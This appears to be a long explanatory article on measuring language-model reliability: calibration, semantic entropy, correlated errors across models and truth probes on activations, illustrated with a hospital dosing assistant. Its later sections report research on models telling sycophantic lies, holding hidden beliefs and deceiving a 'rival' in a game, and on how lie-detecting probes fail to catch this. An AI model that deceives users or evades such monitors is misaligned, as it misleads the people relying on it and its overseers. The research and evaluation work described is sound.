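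Calibration has improved less steadily than accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025, the top model was right 25.3% of the time, with a calibration error of 50 on a 100-point scale. (This version of calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.) By autumn 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the same test had reached 54.8%, with an error of 39. The next two entries were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51, a difference that a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

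The repairs by Zhai and colleagues showed that these errors are also partly due to faults in the test. The exam was also hard by design, because contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly, and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard questions.

### Perfect calibration with a hidden danger

Suppose another dosing assistant answers 500 routine cases and 500 rare ones, and reports 80% confidence in every answer. It is right on 95% of the routine cases and 65% of the rare ones, or 475 + 325 = 800 of the 1,000 cases. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the calibration error is zero.

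Yet 175 of the 200 errors are on rare cases, and the stated confidence doesn't help a nurse find them because it is the same for every answer. AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half, so it is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score is 0.16, and its calibration and discrimination terms are both zero.

A second assistant gives the same answers but says "95%" on routine cases and "65%" on rare ones. Its AUROC is 0.73 and its Brier score is 0.1375. Both assistants have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, so ECE does not distinguish them, although only the second gives the nurse any reason to check rare cases first.

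The first assistant's stated confidence of 80% matches its accuracy across all its answers, but when a nurse asks about a rare case, the chance of an error is 35%, not 20%. The calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In a specialist hospital where nine in ten patients were rare cases, the assistant would be right 68% of the time but would still report 80% confidence.

### Calibration within subgroups

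One remedy is to require calibration separately in each group that matters, so that among answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right for routine cases and 80% are right for rare ones. In symbols:

P(right | confidence = p, group = g) = p, for every confidence level p and group g

The assistant that always says "80%" is underconfident by 15 points on routine cases and overconfident by 15 on rare ones. LifeEval shows a milder version of this problem in a real model, o3. The model's average confidence was within about a tenth of a point of its average score, but its overconfidence rose with difficulty. The slope implies that overconfidence was about 15 points higher on questions where the best possible guess has a 10% chance of success than on those where it has a 90% chance.

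Checking a model's confidence by subgroup takes far more data than checking it overall. If accuracy in a group is around 65%, about 40 answers with known outcomes are enough to estimate it to within 15 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level. Estimating it to within three points takes about 970. At that precision, checking ten groups at five levels of model confidence each could require nearly 50,000 answers, because it involves 50 separate estimates.

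Rare groups take the most work to evaluate. If newborns account for 1% of requests, an evaluator who samples at random has to go through about 97,000 requests to find 970 involving newborns. Deliberately seeking out newborn cases takes less work, and it doesn't distort the overall figures as long as the evaluator weights those cases by their actual share of requests.

Groups also overlap. Six yes-or-no facts about a patient make 64 combinations, and a test set may contain no cases of some of them. Theorists call calibration across many overlapping groups multicalibration, but someone still has to specify the groups. If a hospital doesn't check calibration separately for patients with kidney failure, it will not find out that the assistant is overconfident about them.

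### What post-training damages and recalibration repairs

After a model learns from large amounts of text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Before this stage, models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that post-training made the model's calibration worse, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say this happens even when accuracy improves.

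Overconfidence comes partly from what developers reward. Raters may prefer answers that sound sure. Many tests also give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If tests deducted a point for wrong answers, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. The conversational format also has an effect, because models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user.

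Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe this as a trade-off between alignment and calibration, and say it is an open question whether current training methods can avoid it. In LifeEval, the reasoning models were better calibrated than the chat models even though both had been through extensive post-training, which gives some reason for optimism. Developers can also reward calibration directly during training, or train a model to predict its own accuracy.

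Recalibration corrects a model's confidence without changing the model itself. The developer takes a set of answers with known outcomes, learns a rule for converting the original confidence into a better one, and applies the rule to new answers. In temperature scaling, the rule divides the model's raw scores by a single adjustable number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. For a question with two options, a temperature of 2 turns a 90–10 split into 75–25 without changing the model's answer.

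Isotonic regression is more flexible because its rule can take any shape, as long as raising the original confidence never lowers the new one. For the assistant in the first table, it would change both 60% and 80% to 70%, and 90% to 86%. On those 100 answers, the calibration error would drop from 0.07 to zero and the Brier score from 0.171 to 0.165. AUROC would stay at 0.62, and the assistant would still get 22 answers wrong.

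A rule for adjusting a model's confidence helps less on new answers than on the answers used to fit it, because it also fits chance patterns in those answers. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced Mistral-7B's average calibration error from 0.044 to 0.039, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.035. The paper lists the wrong size for some of its models, so these figures are best taken as rough.

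Neither method would change the confidence of the assistant that always says "80%", because that figure already matches its overall accuracy and gives the rule the same input for every answer. A developer who could identify the rare cases could fit a separate rule for each group and get 95% and 65%, but that requires the subgroup data described above. Recalibration also reproduces any errors in the answer key. If the key marks many right answers as wrong, the corrected confidence will be too low.

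### Should calibration be a main target?

Hu and colleagues make a strong practical argument that developers should measure and optimise calibration alongside accuracy. Software built around a model needs trustworthy confidence estimates to decide when to accept an answer, search for more evidence or involve a person. Adding an external hallucination detector does not remove the problem, because the detector also needs a calibrated threshold.

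Reporting calibration would also take little extra work. Most existing tests already record whether each answer is right, so developers would only have to collect the model's confidence in each one. Yet Hu and colleagues found no calibration figures in any of the reports they examined on major model releases after GPT-4, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in their smaller survey.

Better models cannot be relied on to become calibrated without special effort, though progress may sometimes help. Hu and colleagues studied models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were no better calibrated. However, they measured how errors build up as a model generates text, not whether its stated percentages match its accuracy. The evidence on stated percentages is more mixed. Larger models did better in *ConfidenceBench*, but leading models still differed widely in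 calibration on Humanity's Last Exam.

Another objection is that people prefer direct answers to hedged ones. Hu and colleagues reply that this preference concerns what the nurse sees on the screen. The system can still use the model's confidence without displaying it, for instance to send a doubtful dose to a pharmacist.

Hu and colleagues' broader theory is less convincing. They treat four kinds of failure as miscalibration, including producing "7" too often when someone asks for a random number and writing stereotyped stories. In both cases the model's outputs don't match a desired distribution, so the shared description is accurate. But a developer could fix the random numbers without making a model's stated 95% confidence in a drug dose any more trustworthy, and Hu and colleagues say they do not expect one solution to fix all four failures.

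A calibrated model can still be wrong often, and a hospital may find its error rate unacceptable even if the model predicts that rate accurately. A good confidence estimate also doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. In medical diagnosis, for example, a model may have low confidence and still give an answer because its training favoured answering over asking for another test.

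## Using agreement between repeated answers, and the errors it misses

Repeated sampling is another way to estimate the dosing assistant's confidence. It measures how much the assistant's answers to the same question agree, whereas a stated percentage or token probability describes a single answer. It needs no answer key or access to the model's internals, so a hospital could use it with any model it can query, but it multiplies the computation required.

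### From ten answers to one number

The best-known version is semantic entropy, which has three steps. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* from a method some of them had published a year earlier.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, with its normal randomness switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides. "5 mg" and "five milligrams" go into one group.
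3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is low when most answers fall into one group and high when they are spread over many.

If p_i is the share of answers in group i, then

Semantic entropy = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

Suppose five of the dosing assistant's ten answers are 5 mg, three are 50 mg and two are 15 mg. The three groups add about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 to the entropy, for a total of 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. A nurse who saw a score of 1.03 would have good reason to look up the dose.

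Now suppose the assistant has learned the wrong dose and answers 50 mg all ten times. The answers form one group with a share of 1, and since ln(1) = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers of 5 mg would also have an entropy of 0.

This simple version counts answers. A fuller version weights them by their token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well. Grouping answers by meaning matters more, because without it ten wordings of the same dose would count as ten different answers. But when a model gave the launch of a television service sometimes as a year and sometimes as an exact date, the method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

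### The original test

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school maths. They withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few errors when given them. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

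The researchers also adapted the method to longer texts. They split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Claims whose answers varied were more likely to be false. A hospital could check a page about a drug's side effects in the same way.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, on one run and G12D on the next. The researchers say the method does not cover errors learned from bad data, systematic mistakes in reasoning, or deception. Later studies that find it failing on such errors are consistent with the original result and help show how common those errors are.

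*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) tested semantic entropy and similar scores on two older models. On one set of open-ended questions, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was right 28% of the time. Among answers that scored above 0.6 on the best agreement measure, 63% were right. That is a large improvement, but more than a third were still wrong. The best measure also varied between sets of questions, so a hospital would have to test several on its own questions.

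### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's main answer. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy on self-consistent errors and on errors where the answers varied.

| Model | Science: repeated | Science: varying | Trivia: repeated | Trivia: varying |
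|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. When all the samples repeat the same error, the entropy is at or near its minimum, so a right answer can hardly have lower entropy. Some right answers vary a little between samples, and the detector ranks those as more suspicious than the repeated errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

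The usefulness of checking agreement depends on how many errors repeat. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when Llama 3 8B answered questions about Wikipedia passages, all ten samples were identical for about 12% of its errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and 12 of them repeat. If a detector's AUROC is 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.52 on the repeated ones, its overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.87. That overall score looks good even though the detector does little better than chance on the 12 repeated errors.

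Now suppose a more accurate model makes only 22 varying errors but the same 12 repeated ones. The detector's AUROC falls to 0.78. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen and Llama families, where larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A detector that works well on one model may therefore work less well on a newer, more accurate version.

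The share of repeated errors also depends on the subject. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models learn these misconceptions from human writing and repeat them. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompt and found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted. On Med-HALT, a medical test, a much larger share of errors appeared under some prompts but not others, which suggests that the models were often guessing. Checking for agreement should catch more of these inconsistent errors than persistent ones, but a hospital can't assume that its own questions resemble Med-HALT.

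High agreement is also weak evidence on very hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement between its answers, at 0.89, but the lowest correlation between agreement and correctness, at 0.20. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, according to a summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi cautions that the data came from students' separate runs, which did not record the exact model version. Some of the agreement also came from models' tendency to favour certain letters in a multiple-choice list.

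### Majority voting and reasoning models

Developers also use repeated answers to choose a final answer by taking the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Suppose a model gives the right dose 60% of the time and one particular wrong dose 40% of the time. A majority vote over 15 answers is then right 79% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to 21%, because taking more samples makes the more common answer, which is now the wrong one, more likely to win.

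*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses the term "backfire" for cases where voting lowers the chance of a right answer. Althoubi reports that this happened on 56.6% of the GPQA-Diamond problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Neither agreement nor token-level entropy in a few samples could identify the problems on which voting would backfire.

Written reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning, so the rest of the model stayed the same. The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's wrong answers are 50 mg, 50 mg, 50 mg and 15 mg, three of the six pairs match, so the measure is 0.5.

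This chance rose in all ten comparisons with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it went from 0.38 to 0.51 on maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. The two modes fail on different problems, which could have distorted the comparison, but the result also held on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers.

However, reasoning also made the model right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The assistant would therefore make fewer errors with reasoning on, but agreement would be a weaker guide to the errors that remained. Giving more weight to confident answers did not clearly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test set.

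### Certain errors and misleading documents

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after a harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors passed the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more varied prompts and found a range of 9% to 43%. High-certainty errors appeared whether the researchers measured certainty by token probabilities or by semantic entropy.

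These errors may occur because the prompt made the right answer harder to retrieve. *HACK* treats them as a mismatch between a model's knowledge and its output, which makes them look like dishonesty, but a prompt about a child's school project gives a model no evident reason to misreport what it knows.

In one comparison using trivia questions, the errors Llama made with certainty under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. The errors are therefore not just noise, but the overlap is far from complete, so rewording a question should expose many errors that repeating it word for word would miss.

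Misleading documents have a similar effect. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters the same questions with no document, with an accurate one, and with one that another model had rewritten to include a plausible falsehood. They sampled 15 answers each time. With the false document, the share of correct answers was close to zero for many questions. On questions the models had mostly answered correctly without a document, the wrong answers they gave with the false document tended to have lower token-level uncertainty than their earlier correct answers.

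Following a supplied document is usually what the developer wants, so low uncertainty here does not mean the model is malfunctioning. But if the dosing assistant retrieves an outdated drug list, it can give the outdated dose ten times out of ten. Asking again with the same list does not check whether the list is current, so the nurse would have to repeat the search with a different source.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

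A developer might try to avoid this problem by training a model on its own record of successes and failures. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open models, each small enough to run on a single processor. They used multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, and kept some topics out of training for use in testing. The medical models, for example, trained on subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

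Each model had to estimate its chance of being right before it answered, without reasoning in writing. The researchers compared this estimate with two other numbers. One was accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the concentration of its answers:

Concentration = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Concentration is 1 if a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated percentages and accuracy was 0.04. After training, estimates from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out topics. Part of the gain may come from the switch from written percentages to a probe.

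The average hides a serious weakness. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its concentration is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 97% in the first case and 1% in the second. An accuracy estimate that rises with concentration will therefore be high when actual accuracy is very high or very low, and lower in between, so plotting the estimate against actual accuracy gives a U shape.

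On the medical questions, Yax and colleagues found that the trained estimate for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The estimate was high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). This is probably because the test questions were much closer to the training questions. The test was multiplication by a one-digit number, while training included addition of one-digit numbers and multiplication by two-digit ones.

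To check this explanation, the researchers tested every trained model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their estimates still tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but followed concentration more closely on science and medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their estimates followed concentration on every set. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the estimate followed concentration instead of accuracy. The correlation with distance was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

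The probe may have just been reading an answer that the model had almost finished computing, so Yax and colleagues repeated the work with the probe halfway through the network. The estimates still followed concentration but lost most of their ability to track accuracy on arithmetic. Concentration therefore seems to be a more general signal, while tracking accuracy depends on having seen similar questions.

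One explanation for these missed errors is that a model has no direct access to the truth, and a false belief it holds firmly can produce the same internal signal as a true one. On familiar kinds of question, training can add information about how often the model fails. On unfamiliar ones, the model's confidence estimate depends on how settled its answer is, so a consistently repeated error looks the same as a correct answer.

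The researchers note that they tested only a few question sets and relatively small models, compressed to save memory. They did not test written reasoning or open-ended answers, and they measured distance from the training data in only one way. Larger models might do better. But a hospital that trained such an estimate on adult doses and tested it on adult doses could get an excellent result and still learn little about how well the estimate works for newborns.

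### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error that the first one repeats, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. They also improved an error detector by adding information from a second model's activations. *HACK* also reports low overlap between pairs of models, at 0.09 to 0.16, but its definition appears to count questions that both models answered correctly, which would make the figure smaller.

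Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined cases where both models in a pair were wrong, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These figures and the 9.6% measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only cases where both models were wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted cases where the second model was right. Suppose the second model is wrong on 30% of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those. It then repeats 18% of the first model's errors, and comparing the two models' answers would expose the other 82%.

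The correlations probably overstate shared false beliefs somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement. The questions also came from MMLU and related benchmarks, whose answer keys contain mistakes. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the leaderboard records a shared error, and this should happen most often with accurate models.

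That may partly explain why more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Models from the same company also made more similar errors. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer therefore can't assume that models from different companies will make independent errors.

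This limits what voting can achieve. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question about a drug interaction wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each model's errors instead come from a misconception that all three share, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more models with the same misconception cannot bring that below 5%.

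### What unanimous answers are worth

A score based only on a set of answers cannot distinguish between two cases that produce the same answers. A check can catch an error only if it changes something the error depends on. Resampling can expose guesses, and rewording can expose answers that depend on the phrasing. A second model can expose a mistake peculiar to the first, and a second source can expose a bad document. If an outdated dose appears in the textbooks and websites that every model learned from, the answers may still agree on that dose under all of these checks.

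How much a nurse can trust ten matching answers from an AI assistant depends on how often the assistant repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, with ten samples for each, and gets 900 right. If all ten samples match for 85% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones, then 765 right answers and 12 wrong ones are unanimous. A unanimous answer therefore has about a 1.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for answers in general.

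If all 100 errors repeat, there are 765 right and 100 wrong unanimous answers, so a unanimous answer has an 11.6% chance of being wrong. Unanimous answers would then be slightly less reliable than the average answer. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, the hospital would have to check a sample of unanimous answers against a reference that does not come from the same model.

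## Reading truth from a model's internal activations

If the dosing assistant answers 50 mg ten times out of ten, it may have learned the wrong dose, or it may be following instructions to promote a high-dose product. Repeated sampling can't distinguish these cases because the answers are the same. In the second case, though, the assistant's activations might still contain the correct dose, and researchers train truth probes to detect such information. A probe that worked would expose these honesty gaps.

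### Building a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France". A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the numbers from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the whole statement.

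The simplest probe is the difference of means. Suppose each list had two numbers instead of thousands, and the lists averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true average gives the weights (2, −1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) then scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The average true statement scores 5 and the average false one scores 0. With the cutoff halfway between them, at 2.5, the probe classes the new statement as true.

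Logistic regression uses a weighted sum too, but it turns the sum into a probability and chooses the weights that best fit the labels:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With thousands of weights and perhaps a thousand statements, the probe can fit patterns that appear in the training set only by chance. Researchers therefore test it on new topics as well as new statements. A probe trained on some capital cities and tested on others might have learned something about geography that doesn't help it classify statements about drug doses.

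Building a probe involves many choices. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of probe, several layers and three ways of combining tokens on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose logistic regression at layer 33 with averaged tokens because probes trained this way on one set of statements worked best on the others. Their results on those sets are slightly optimistic because they used the same sets to make the choice.

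### Searching without labels

Labels are hard to get for questions that nobody can answer. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces them with a rule of logic. The researcher turns each question into a pair, such as "Is the starting dose 5 mg? Yes" and "Is the starting dose 5 mg? No". Exactly one of the two is right, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

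Loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researcher subtracts the average activations of the "yes" versions from those of each "yes" version, and does the same for "no". Otherwise a probe could get a loss of zero by detecting the word "yes".

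The loss is just as low if the probe always gives the high probability to the false version, so someone still has to work out which end of the scale means "true". A more serious problem is that any property that belongs to exactly one version of each pair satisfies the formula as well as truth does. Examples include being the answer most people would give and being the answer the model is about to give.

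### The early dispute

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for simple statements about six topics, such as cities and animals. It predicted which statements were true better than methods based on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark argued the same year that a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, so a linear probe can tell them apart, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. A probe might have learned, for instance, that "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, which wouldn't help it classify "Paris is not the capital of France".

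In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements, using Llama 3.1 8B. These probes separated true from false about as well as probes on the original statements did. This suggests that the activations contained the information and the earlier probes had failed to detect it.

The original probes may also have learned only which words occur in true statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training classifiers on the text alone, using short sequences of characters and words. On Marks and Tegmark's two sets of number comparisons, these classifiers were right 97% to 99% of the time. If all the numbers are below a hundred, for example, a sentence that begins "Ninety-six is larger than" is nearly always true. A high probe score on those sets is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

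Wording did not explain the transfer between sets. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons was right 49% of the time on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were right 97% of the time. Garg calls the text-only score a floor and calculates how much of the range above it a probe covers:

Share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did similarly well on negated translations, scoring 96% to 99% against a floor of 50%. These results still support the original claim about transfer, although some of the evidence first given for it does not. Garg's classifiers only count word sequences, so the controls can't rule out that the probes detect something close to truth, such as plausibility, rather than truth itself.

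### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested how well probes trained on one kind of statement work on other kinds. They collected about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds: true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, or within a fictional world ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A fifth set had 4,000 judgements about whether an action was wrong.

They also built two sets of lies. One contained sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers first asked science and maths questions neutrally and, much as MASK does, treated the answers as the model's beliefs. They then asked again, adding an introduction in which a user described impressive credentials and gave a preferred answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. They matched each lie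 with an honest case that had the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred the model's original answer.

For the second set, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers supplied true and false statements as its replies and counted the true ones as lies, because the user would expect false ones.

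Probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on had an AUROC above 0.95. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. On the two sets of lies, the same probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

The failure on sycophantic lies matters more in a hospital, where a model might agree with a consultant's mistaken dose. The other failure depends on a debatable decision to label true statements as lies. Under that labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes did neither consistently. A nurse who wants to know the right dose would prefer the probe that tracks literal truth, even though it would score 0.

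When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets, it did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. A general truth direction therefore exists in this model's activations, but training a probe on one kind of statement isn't enough to find it. Ying and colleagues explain this with what they call the truthfulness spectrum, in which some directions separate true from false on every set, others on several sets, and others on only one.

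To isolate these directions, they found a direction that worked on all the sets, removed it from the activations, and searched again. After removing the shared directions, they could still find directions that worked on one set but were near chance on the others. A probe trained on one kind of statement can mix shared and specific directions, so a high score on that kind doesn't show how well the probe will do on other kinds.

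The overlap between two probes' weights predicts transfer almost perfectly if the comparison takes the test data into account:

Similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B))

The similarity measure uses Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, to give more weight to directions along which the activations vary. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for the ordinary version without Σ. Calculating it requires a second probe already trained on the new kind of lie, so it can explain a failure after the fact but can't be used to predict one.

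After post-training, the models represented sycophancy less like other kinds of truth. Probes trained on four of those other kinds detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, before chat training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more tightly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, although the comparison doesn't show that it causes the sycophancy.

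### Collecting examples of a failure before it happens

Training on every set fixed the problem only because Ying and colleagues already had examples of both kinds of lie. They tested the joint probe on new examples of familiar kinds, and they warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss a new kind of deception. A hospital would therefore have to predict how its assistant might mislead people, elicit many examples of it doing so, and establish what it believed in each one.

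That can take a lot of work. Llama 70B changed its answer to agree with the user only 8.5% of the time, so collecting 600 sycophantic lies at that rate would take about 7,000 questions. The hospital might also have to start again after an update, since further post-training could move the directions the probe relies on.

Developers can collect lies more easily by instructing a model to lie, but a detector's success on those lies is a poor guide to how well it detects others. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models, and all four did better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models that had been trained to hold hidden beliefs and whose written reasoning confirmed those beliefs. The two activation probes and the detector based on token probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that read the models' reasoning still performed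 well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from the test's design, which favoured models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### When the true answer and the expected answer coincide

A developer might fit a probe on neutral dosing questions that the assistant answers correctly. The correct dose is then always the dose the assistant is about to give, so the labels can't determine whether the probe has learned the correct dose or the assistant's answer. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and demonstrates it with a game.

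The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't succeed by reading the letter. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials only and another on both ally and rival trials, then tested both probes on new rival trials. The last two columns give each probe's AUROC for the secret value.

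| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies only | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward but gave rivals the same answer every time | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

On ally trials, the secret value and the answer the game calls for are the same, so fitting a probe to either is the same calculation. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the answer the game calls for, which is also the answer this model gives. The score of 0.006 alone is not enough to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

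Reversing the score would correct the probe on the first two models' rival trials, but it would make the probe wrong on ally trials and worse on the third model. A developer can't tell from the ally trials whether a model is like the first two or the third.

A buyer who tests probes only on truthful answers can miss large differences between them. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and compared a single probe used throughout with a new probe fitted for each prompt. With one prompt, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, where the model answered honestly, but on rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

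The remedy is to add cases where the model answers falsely and label them with the truth, which again requires examples of the failure. Jayabahu's experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels, because the mixed probe also trained on about twice as many examples. The secret value was also in the prompt, so the probe may have picked up a copy of it rather than something the model had worked out. When Jayabahu made the models infer the value, none of them deceived reliably.

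### Typos, word order and translation

Probes can also be tested on ordinary variation in writing, such as the misspellings and unusual phrasing found in clinical notes. Haller and colleagues altered statements from four test sets by adding typos and stray punctuation, reversing the word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score could not be due just to using a probe on text unlike its training data.

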